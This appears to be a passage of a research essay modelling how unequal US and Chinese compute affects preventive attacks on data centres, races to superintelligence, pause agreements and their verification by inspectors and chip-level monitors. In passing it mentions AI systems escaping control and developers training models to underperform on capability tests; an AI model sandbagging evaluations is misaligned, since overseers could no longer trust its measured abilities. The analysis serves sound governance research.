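A quantitative model of attacks on compute projects American and Chinese compute forward to the point where each country could build superintelligence, then calculates how much later that point would arrive if the country lost some of its chips. In the model, China's share of world compute falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack, as the United States closes off imports, smuggling and rentals. The model also assumes that AI does more and more of the research, and that the attacked country keeps building at full speed.

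Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's chips in a single attack makes little difference, because so many new ones are on the way. Suppose a country's compute doubles every six months. If an attack destroys 90 percent of its chips, 90 percent of its future supply, or both, the remaining supply keeps doubling.

| What the country loses | Delay in getting back to its old total | Delay in reaching four times its old total |
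|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 5.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 90% of future supply | none | 18 months |
| Both | 20 months | 20 months |

By this estimate, destroying data centres alone falls just short of the six months in Delaney's definition. Losing future chip supply matters far more if a country still needs many more chips, and hardly matters if it already has enough.

The full model has the same pattern. Losing chip factories causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long as losing data centres. Losing both adds little to the peak, but the attack stays effective until later in the race. The delays are longest when the attacker keeps destroying 90 percent of new chips every month, which amounts to a continuing war. Even then, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. The model's overall estimate for extensive attacks is a delay of one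 to five years.

The victim could recover faster by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of them to its leading developer solely for research, which nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both data centres and factories. Estimates for the end of 2025 put the US total at about 14 million H100 equivalents, of which OpenAI was using about 850,000 for research and training. If the country had lost 90 percent of its chips and pooled nine-tenths of the rest, one developer would have had about 1.3 million for research, more than OpenAI was using.

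China had about 2 million H100 equivalents, so the same proportional loss would have left it with only 180,000. The leader can therefore absorb a loss that would put the follower out of the race, which makes MAIM lopsided. The model's author thinks a Chinese attack on American compute would be almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy more sites with armed forces less able to reach them.

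These results depend on generous assumptions about how quickly the victim could recover. Nobody knows how quickly a government could take over thousands of scattered chips and make them work together. Investors might also refuse to fund new data centres that an enemy could destroy, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead. The model also considers only physical destruction. A cyberattack that ruined months of training without damaging equipment might achieve more for the same level of provocation, but no comparable estimate exists.

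### Taiwan

Most of the future supply in that calculation would come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade could cut the United States off from these chips without a strike on American soil. The blockade would do the most damage early, before most of the chips needed for superintelligence had been made, but that is also when Beijing would have the least evidence that superintelligence was coming. By the time the evidence was strong, American companies might already have installed the chips they needed.

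A blockade could even help the leading American lab. In the model, if the attacker disrupts only the supply of new chips and a frightened government pools the existing ones, its top developer can end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Other American companies and their customers would bear the loss.

A blockade would also hurt China, which relies on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes, whether it imports, smuggles or rents them. American export controls reduce this harm, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can get, the less it loses if the supply stops. Rapid growth in Chinese chipmaking would reduce it further. Controls that widen the American lead could therefore remove one of Beijing's reasons to leave Taiwan's factories alone and give it another reason to want them stopped.

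China claimed Taiwan long before anyone trained a language model, so chips are not the main cause of the dispute. But a war that began for other reasons could still lead to attacks on compute. Delaney notes that once China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish.

Researchers could track this risk by measuring what share of each country's new compute depends on Taiwanese factories and how many months its existing chips could sustain its leading projects without new ones. If both countries' dependence fell at the same rate, neither would gain much from a blockade, but China would gain more if its own dependence fell first.

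### When leaders would be most tempted

MAIM treats attack as a standing threat that deters rivals. Scholars of preventive war ask when a government would launch one. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their framework's four variables from the later RAND version of the study. A compute gap could affect each of these variables.

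| Variable | How a compute gap could affect it |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | A gap that is growing fast suggests a larger and earlier shift |
| How well an attack would work | A victim with few sites and few spare chips recovers slowly |
| What an attack would cost | A victim with more compute may retaliate harder, especially in cyberspace |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | A rival that already uses its chips for coercion looks likely to demand more later |

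Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first state to get there will stay ahead. Clark explains that a lagging state has less reason to fight if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because it can then expect to catch up. In this framework, the size of the compute gap affects the risk mainly through the consequences leaders expect from it.

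The variables also interact. In the example from *Demonstrating Restraint* where exploitation is five times as bad as war, the 20 percent threshold assumes that an attack is sure to work. If it had only an even chance of working and failure would still mean war, the threshold would be 40 percent. Below a one-in-five chance of success, a government would never attack, however much it feared exploitation. But for a cyberattack that works one time in five and carries only a one-in-ten risk of war, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Cheap, deniable sabotage is therefore a more realistic danger than a missile strike, even if the sabotage usually fails.

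Burdette and Demelash conclude that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although most discussion of MAIM is about a follower attacking to stop the leader. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of their paper, keeps this finding. The figures on pooling also support this conclusion. A leader attacking a follower with a seventh of its compute would have less to destroy than a follower attacking the leader, and the follower would find it harder to rebuild. The leader would also know from its own experience that AGI was possible, while a follower might have to act on reports from spies.

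A larger gap in computing power could make the follower more desperate but less able to attack the leader's compute. The leader would be more able to attack, but also less worried while the follower is far behind. The leader's temptation to attack should peak when the follower starts to catch up. Researchers who study only the follower's fear would miss this danger from the leader.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

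A state that can still destroy its rival's cities has less reason to fear conquest, however far behind it falls in AI. The case for a preventive attack is therefore much stronger if superintelligence could let the rival prevent nuclear retaliation.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state leading in AI could not eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent. It would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build a defence that stopped the rest, and it could not test either plan under real conditions. The defender could deploy decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways of delivering warheads. Delaney similarly argues that even an ingenious attack that disabled most of an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups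 to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to undermine the societies they live in.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that breaks through cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. But Fearon's problem of testing would apply to any such weapon. The weapon would have to work the first time, against an opponent trying to surprise the attacker, and a failure rate of a few percent could lead to the destruction of several cities.

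Fearon's argument seems stronger on present evidence, but it would prevent an attack only if leaders believed it. As Mueller argues in the same collection, a mistaken fear of a disarming strike is enough to motivate an attack.

Nuclear weapons also help protect data centres, because a state that loses its AI industry to an attack may retaliate. A leader who fully trusts nuclear deterrence has little to fear from a rival's AI and a good reason not to attack it. A leader who thinks deterrence has already failed can't count on it to limit the victim's response. The most dangerous leader is one who believes that deterrence works today but will fail in two years. That leader would expect nuclear weapons to keep a limited attack from escalating now, and would expect to be helpless after waiting.

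Mazarr sees little sign of this thinking in Washington or Beijing so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports on China describe experts who expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that a single dramatic breakthrough could change their minds.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening data centres, hiding them or preparing to replace them. Punishment means threatening to retaliate. Reassurance means offering the rival something, such as transparency or shared technology, that makes restraint look better than an attack.

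Threats of punishment work best against missile strikes, since everyone can see where a missile came from. The victim of a cyberattack or a suspicious fire may not be sure whom to punish, and a threat to start a war over a few burnt-out transformers is hard to believe. Denial suits these cases better because it does not depend on identifying the attacker. But some forms of denial make reassurance harder. If the United States hides a data centre to protect it, China cannot tell whether the site is a backup or a secret superintelligence project.

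*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a policy based mostly on denial, inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The goal is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many choices open as possible for afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr recommends much the same, and adds that the United States and China should formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress.

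Supporters of MAIM and supporters of resilience give opposite advice about vulnerability. According to Delaney, someone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the tightest cyber security so that rivals can see in. Someone who would rather the United States raced ahead should harden the data centres and learn to train models across many sites. A rival will notice that these latter measures look a lot like the Rideout strategy. Because a state that can survive an attack can also keep racing during one, outsiders may not be able to tell which it intends.

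Moving from exposed to hardened data centres could itself be dangerous, because the move takes time and a rival that expects to lose its targets has a reason to strike before it is finished. This is the commitment problem again, caused here by the decline in the rival's chance of a successful attack. Building resilience early, before anyone thinks superintelligence is near, should carry less of this risk than rushing it through in a crisis.

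Resilience also requires spare chips. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that demand for AI compute exceeds supply, leaving little spare capacity for use after a disruption. A company has no commercial reason to keep billions of dollars' worth of chips idle in case of war. It could, however, switch the chips that serve its customers to research after a disruption. A country might therefore protect its AI research fairly cheaply, while its businesses and hospitals lost the AI services they relied on.

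### Spreading compute out, at home and abroad

In the RAND version of their study, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening data centres and building in redundancy, so that AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Some dispersal is happening anyway, because American companies that struggle to get power and permits at home are building in the Gulf and elsewhere.

Building abroad exposes compute to enemies who could not reach it at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The strikes cut off power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and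 intelligence work. The attack was part of a wider war and had nothing to do with stopping superintelligence, so it is weak evidence for MAIM. It does show that a state will attack data centres in a third country that belong to a nuclear power's company.

Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences can reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect a site's power supply. Overseas data centres can also become concentrated in a few places. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* cites the 2019 drone attack on two Saudi oil facilities, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. A few huge data centres in the Gulf would be similarly exposed. The host government would also gain leverage over those who build there, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive.

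Four quantities would help researchers estimate the temptation to attack, and dispersal changes them all.

| Quantity | Effect of dispersal at home | Effect of dispersal abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute at the largest sites | Falls | Falls, unless the new sites cluster in one region |
| Time to rebuild | Shorter if other sites have spare chips | Also depends on the host's cooperation |
| Detectability | Small sites are harder to find | More governments know where the sites are |
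| Leaders' estimates of a rival's lead | Less certain | Less certain, with disputes over whose chips they are |

The share of computing power at the largest sites is the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that the biggest data centre in the world has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. That is less than a tenth of the US total at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of the total now. No single site is critical to the country as a whole. But one site might hold most of a developer's training chips, so researchers should calculate the share for each leading project as well as for each country.

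To estimate how long rebuilding would take, researchers could collect cases in which fires, storms or attacks put data centres out of action, starting with the three Amazon sites, and record how long each data centre took to recover half and then all of its capacity. Rebuilding after a large attack on AI data centres would take longer than in these cases. Most of them would involve ordinary servers, which are easier to replace than AI chips, and the owners could buy replacements in a normal market. After a large attack, every victim would want the same transformers and chips at once.

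Researchers need two separate tests of detectability. In the first, analysts would search satellite images of 100 areas, half of which contained a large AI data centre, and researchers would count missed sites and false alarms. In the second, the analysts would try to tell whether a known site was training a new model or serving customers. MAIM depends on the second skill, and the first test would provide little evidence of it. Repeating both tests with smaller sites would show how well states could hide compute by dispersing it. An estimate of the response window, the time a state has to act after it detects that a rival is secretly advancing, would also help.

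Leaders' estimates of a rival's lead are the hardest to obtain, and dispersing compute across many sites could raise or lower them. A government that sees 200 small data centres cannot easily tell how many of them work as one project, so it might relax or it might assume that they all do. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds the same ambiguity in preventive action generally, since uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong but could also deter leaders from taking a great risk against a danger they cannot measure. An experiment on this would have to vary the number of sites and the certainty of the estimate separately, because in real life dispersal changes both.

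## Racing, and agreements to hold back, when compute is unequal

A state that fears its rival's AI can try to get ahead, or the two states can agree to slow down. Several researchers have used game theory to work out which a self-interested state would choose. Their models give different answers, and some of the best known describe two equal rivals, so those need adjusting before they apply to countries with very different amounts of compute.

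### Races between equals

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Neither knows what the other will choose. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- A is what the first country to develop AGI gains.
- B is what the other country gains, for example by adopting the technology later.
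- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, for example because an AI system escapes control.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. When its rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, and each can expect 50 instead of the 60 it could expect if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates bears c whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its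 chance of coming first.

Countries can also revise their choice over time. In a version of the game with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if careful development has a high payoff in the rounds before AGI and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With c at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, the payoff per round has to be about 0.7 higher for careful development than for rushing. At a 50 percent chance, it has to be 6 higher. Restraint should therefore get harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

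Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models competition between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Repeated play worsens the competition in this model, whereas it can help in Abraham and colleagues' game. But Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

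In both of those models, a worse disaster can give states a reason to cooperate. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it may make no difference. In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy an AGI. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but a failure ruins both. Each player deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from failure is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of that comparison.

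Suppose deployment costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. A player will deploy once the prize exceeds 1.25. If failure would mean a loss of 100, deployment is worthwhile on balance only when the prize exceeds about 26. With a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to about 251, but the players would still deploy at 1.25. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the higher threshold the "suicide region". Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one.

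Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Abraham and colleagues' game gives the same result, since c no longer affects a country's choice once its rival is accelerating. The suicide region therefore describes a race that can no longer be stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that either country is in such a race. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think no opponent is certain to do so and that a state's restraint can influence its rival.

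Fear of disaster can speed up the race. If a player in Tan's example believes that its own AGI is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, and failure would mean a loss of 100, deploying first is worth an extra 5. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even without a prize. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 49 percent, more than a country with a large lead would probably offer.

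### Races with a front-runner

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same odds, and so does Tan. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a front-runner and a laggard, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a country faster but carries a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins. The gap between the two countries, which includes computing power, determines their odds. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

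Their formulas give the following outcomes when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The harm from losing control is given as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Cost of losing control | Equal rivals | Front-runner with an 88 percent chance of winning at equal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other | Front-runner pauses, laggard races |
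| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the danger is large, a compute gap removes the need for trust, because the leading state will pause whatever the trailing state does. When the danger is moderate, a gap makes a mutual pause impossible, because once the leading state stops, the trailing state tries to overtake it.

The laggard is tempted to race because in this model only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so a laggard that races and loses does no harm. In Abraham and colleagues' game, both countries are harmed if either one accelerates, whoever wins. If the front-runner in that game had a 90 percent chance of coming first, accelerating could raise its chance by at most 10 percentage points, a gain worth 8. A laggard that doubled its chance from 10 to 20 percent would also gain 8. A harm of 10 to each country would deter both.

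So the effect of a gap in compute depends on whether a reckless state that is behind can cause a catastrophe without winning the race. It probably can, since an AI system doesn't have to be the best in the world to escape control or help someone build a biological weapon. If Chinese leaders believe this, a large American lead gives them less reason to race than the model of Roussel and colleagues implies.

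Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite expert statements, government summits and opinion polls, but the polls are only of Americans, and none of this evidence measures how Chinese or American leaders weigh that danger against losing the race.

### Whether speed makes the race safer

Most of these models treat speed as a danger because developers in a hurry take fewer precautions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that moving faster could make war less likely. In Kreps's view, states are most likely to misjudge each other while AI is powerful but hard to assess, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Reaching AGI quickly would shorten that period. AGI might also help leaders predict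 how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction. Kreps assumes that governments can tell roughly how advanced their rivals' AI is, for example from published test results and the scale of training.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed of the race is itself dangerous. AI companies used to hold some models back for many months before release. By 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors relax theirs. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene. The Cold War powers had years to develop deterrence theory and confidence-building measures, but the balance between AI developers can change within weeks.

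Kreps's argument depends on a degree of openness that competition seems to discourage. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If AGI is only a few years away, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is less reason to hurry through it.

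A country with a large lead in compute may not have to choose between speed and safety, because it can slow down for a while and still stay ahead. How long it can slow down depends on how the follower catches up.

### How long a pause could last

Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models how long such a pause could hold.

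Gan's follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress = own research + diffusion from the leader

Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. Suppose the leader has stopped and the follower is 100 points behind. Each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap through diffusion. It gains about 17 points a month at first, which would close the gap in six months if it continued, but less than 5 a month once it is 10 points behind. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months.

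Gan's main example also has a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader could pause alone for a year. In the model, the chance of global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for a year and continues its safety research. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent, but a mutual pause can last longer. The chance falls to 7 percent with a mutual pause of 24 months and to 2.3 percent with one of 36 months.

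These figures assume that all danger ends once one country reaches the final milestone. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it reaches it too, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. A domestic ceiling on monthly risk, adopted by the leader alone, can raise the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

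During a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.5, so research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. The time it needs to catch up, which is the leader's response window, shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

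Gan tests whether the agreement survives by giving each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating.

A shorter window requires faster detection, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. In the main example, that amount buys enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that length at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

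| Terms | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause less dangerous, so both countries value it more and have less reason to cheat. The figure for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, marks when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up, whereas the other figures mark when deterrence fails. Gan's equations imply that in a longer pause, deterrence would last until about month 37 if monitoring cost half as much.

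That is well short of Plan A's five years. By month 54, a follower would need only about six weeks to catch up. Plan A would also pause at a higher capability level than Gan's main example, and Gan assumes that better models speed up research. On these assumptions, Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

Gan's standard for deterrence is also low, because at the threshold, cheating still succeeds 68 percent of the time. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring the countries would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of detecting cheating in time. A government that insisted on a 90 percent chance would find no affordable agreement.

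All these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, so cheating benefits the follower only if it can do something important with its brief lead.

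The leader's threat to restart the race if the follower cheats may not be credible either. With the catastrophe risks from the wider model, racing at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Why a steady gap can help

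In Fearon's bargaining theory, inequality is dangerous when states expect it to grow. Gan's pause holds the gap in capability steady. Inequality can then be useful, because a follower needs longer to close a larger gap in secret, which gives the leader more time to respond.

Holding the compute ratio steady is not enough to preserve the time a country has to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, that time shrinks even though both countries' compute grows at the same rate. Two countries could keep a ten-to-one ratio for years while the time to respond fell from months to weeks.

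Gan also varies how much research the follower can do on its own, while keeping the follower six months behind. If compute alone explains the difference in research speed, an elasticity of 0.5 converts those cases into compute ratios.

| Leader's compute to follower's | Time to catch up at the start | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| About 58 to 1 (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
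| About 14 to 1 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| About 6 to 1 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 2 to 1 | 6.0 months | Never |
| 1 to 1 | 4.4 months | Never |

The main example therefore applies to a much larger gap than the real one. With the tenfold average lead of the top five American developers, the agreement would last about six months. Parrack's estimate of the gap between leading labs, 3.5 to 1, is slightly too small for the agreement to begin.

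A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with this follower could start, but it would last only about five months. The faster China closes the gap in chips, the more any agreement will depend on cheap monitoring.

But a large gap can also prevent cooperation. In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the strategic control in an open race. If the leader expected 55 percent instead, cooperation would end at month 10.8, and at 60 percent, at month 2.9. Above about 62 percent, it could never begin, because the follower would gain too little from the agreement and be too tempted to cheat. A country with ten times its rival's compute might well expect more than 62 percent.

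The same compute gap could therefore lengthen the response window and make the follower less willing to sign. Gan changes these inputs one at a time, so the model does not show which effect is stronger. The leader could promise the follower a larger share of the benefits of AI, but the follower would have to trust the leader to keep that promise.

The follower also has to worry that the leader will cheat, since the leader has more chips to hide. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond. If growing compute shortens that window too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4. Gan also assumes that the follower can rejoin the race by restarting, which might not be possible with a tenth of the leader's compute.

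### What inspectors would have to see

To verify a pause, inspectors have to know how many chips each country has, where they are, who controls them and what they are doing. Brundage thinks the number of chips is the easiest to establish. It is harder to establish who controls them, because companies rent chips abroad, and harder still to establish what they are doing. Brundage doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data centre is doing authorised work. Better algorithms add to the problem because they let a country that cheats do more with the same chips.

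One solution is to account for compute as auditors account for money. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors who know what most of a country's chips have been doing can work out how much capacity is unexplained. Brundage calls this "dark compute" and suggests reducing it to an acceptable level.

Gan's model suggests what that level might be. In the model, total compute grows sixteenfold in two years. The response window stays at 12 months only if the compute available to a secret programme doesn't grow, so the programme's share of the total has to halve every six months, falling to about 6 percent of its starting value after two years. Inspectors who kept missing the same percentage of chips would gradually lose the ability to enforce the agreement.

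Closer inspection also reveals more secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, which understates its full burden. Leaks could also help a follower cheat. If inspections doubled the rate of diffusion, the initial response window in Gan's main example would shrink from 12 months to about nine.

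Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that this problem puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same and are built into many other systems. An inspector who examines a leading AI model may see algorithms and training data that matter to the country's army and economy, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces.

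They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise. Members could require military systems to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware. States have deliberately separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos and launching space rockets from above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

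Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies most strongly to limits on military uses of AI. A limit on total training compute would apply to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would still need access to military data centres, which governments may refuse. The cartel would not solve this problem, because labelling a country's military AI would not reveal a secret training run.

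Chips that monitor their own use could reduce the need for human inspectors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. The monitoring processors in a cluster could combine their records and certify that a model was trained with less than a set amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or how the model works. They could also check a chip's approximate location or block unlicensed large training runs. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports.

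If every chip added during a pause had such a device, only the older chips could train a model in secret. Their number would stay fixed, so in Gan's model the response window would stop shrinking. This would require China to fit the devices to chips it made itself, and the United States to trust them. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rivals can examine it, and strong enough to withstand attacks by governments. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. They also think no one yet knows how to stop a developer from training a model to do badly on capability tests, so the devices would be more useful for enforcing limits on compute than on capability.

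### Which numbers to estimate first

The cost of monitoring and the growth rate of compute affect Gan's dates the most. Researchers already track the growth of compute, but no one has measured how much it costs to catch a secret training run. An AI company could help measure this cost by having one team hide 20 small training runs among the ordinary work in its data centres. Auditors with the access a treaty might allow would then try to find them. The company would record how long each search took, what it cost and which trade secrets the auditors learned.

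To deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause, inspectors would have to find a hidden programme within 31 months on average. Two years in, they would have to find it within 15 months on average, and a 90 percent chance of catching it in time would require an average of about two and a half months. An average of ten months in the drill would be fast enough to deter cheating but too slow to satisfy a cautious government. The drill would probably make detection look too easy, because professional spies would hide their work better than a company team.

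Researchers should measure the rate of diffusion next. In Gan's main example, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, but this figure follows from the assumed lag and catch-up time. In a simpler version of the model, diffusion's share is 80 percent if the assumed lead is six months, 94 percent if it is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight. Researchers could look for cases in which a leading developer delayed or withheld a model and check whether its followers slowed down. They would also have to estimate how fast the followers could advance on their own, which depends on the research elasticity.

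The length of a decisive lead matters just as much but is harder to measure. If two equally capable countries pause and a six-month lead would be decisive, no agreement can start at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. If a decisive lead is 12 months, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8. Researchers could ask military planners what they could do with a model 6, 12 or 18 months ahead of their rival's, and how long they would need to put it to use, since a lead that disappears before the armed forces can use it is not worth cheating for.

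## What past power gaps and strategic resources can show

Few states have much compute and none has fought another over it, so nobody can yet measure how often a compute gap leads to war. Researchers can instead study what happened when states were unequal in armies, industry, nuclear weapons or oil. Some of the data go back two centuries, but very few cases involve two nuclear powers.

### Whether equal or unequal rivals fight more

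One old theory is that states of equal strength deter each other, while a large gap makes the stronger one more likely to attack. The opposite theory is that a large gap keeps the peace. In 1972 the political scientists David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested both theories against the record of the great powers from 1820 to 1965. In the nineteenth century there was less war when the great powers were more equal, but in the twentieth there was less when a few of them held most of the power.

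In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found war in five of ten cases where one power was overtaking another and in none of ten other cases. If overtaking made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. That figure assumes the cases are independent, but they are not, since one world war can account for several of them.

*Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes, suggests the opposite. It finds that a larger initial gap makes preventive conflict more likely, and that the moment when a rising state draws level with its rival is not especially dangerous. A state that is far ahead can be surer of winning and can expect to suffer less damage in the war. That reasoning fits a strong state attacking a weak one that has no bomb yet, but it fits the United States and China poorly, because America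 could lose several cities even in a war it was winning.

Comparisons across all countries can mislead. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, scored the conflict between every pair of states from 1954 to 2010. The average score was 0.25 when both states had nuclear weapons and 0.01 when neither did. But most of the non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict. A study of compute gaps should therefore compare rivals with other rivals.

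### Nuclear superiority in crises

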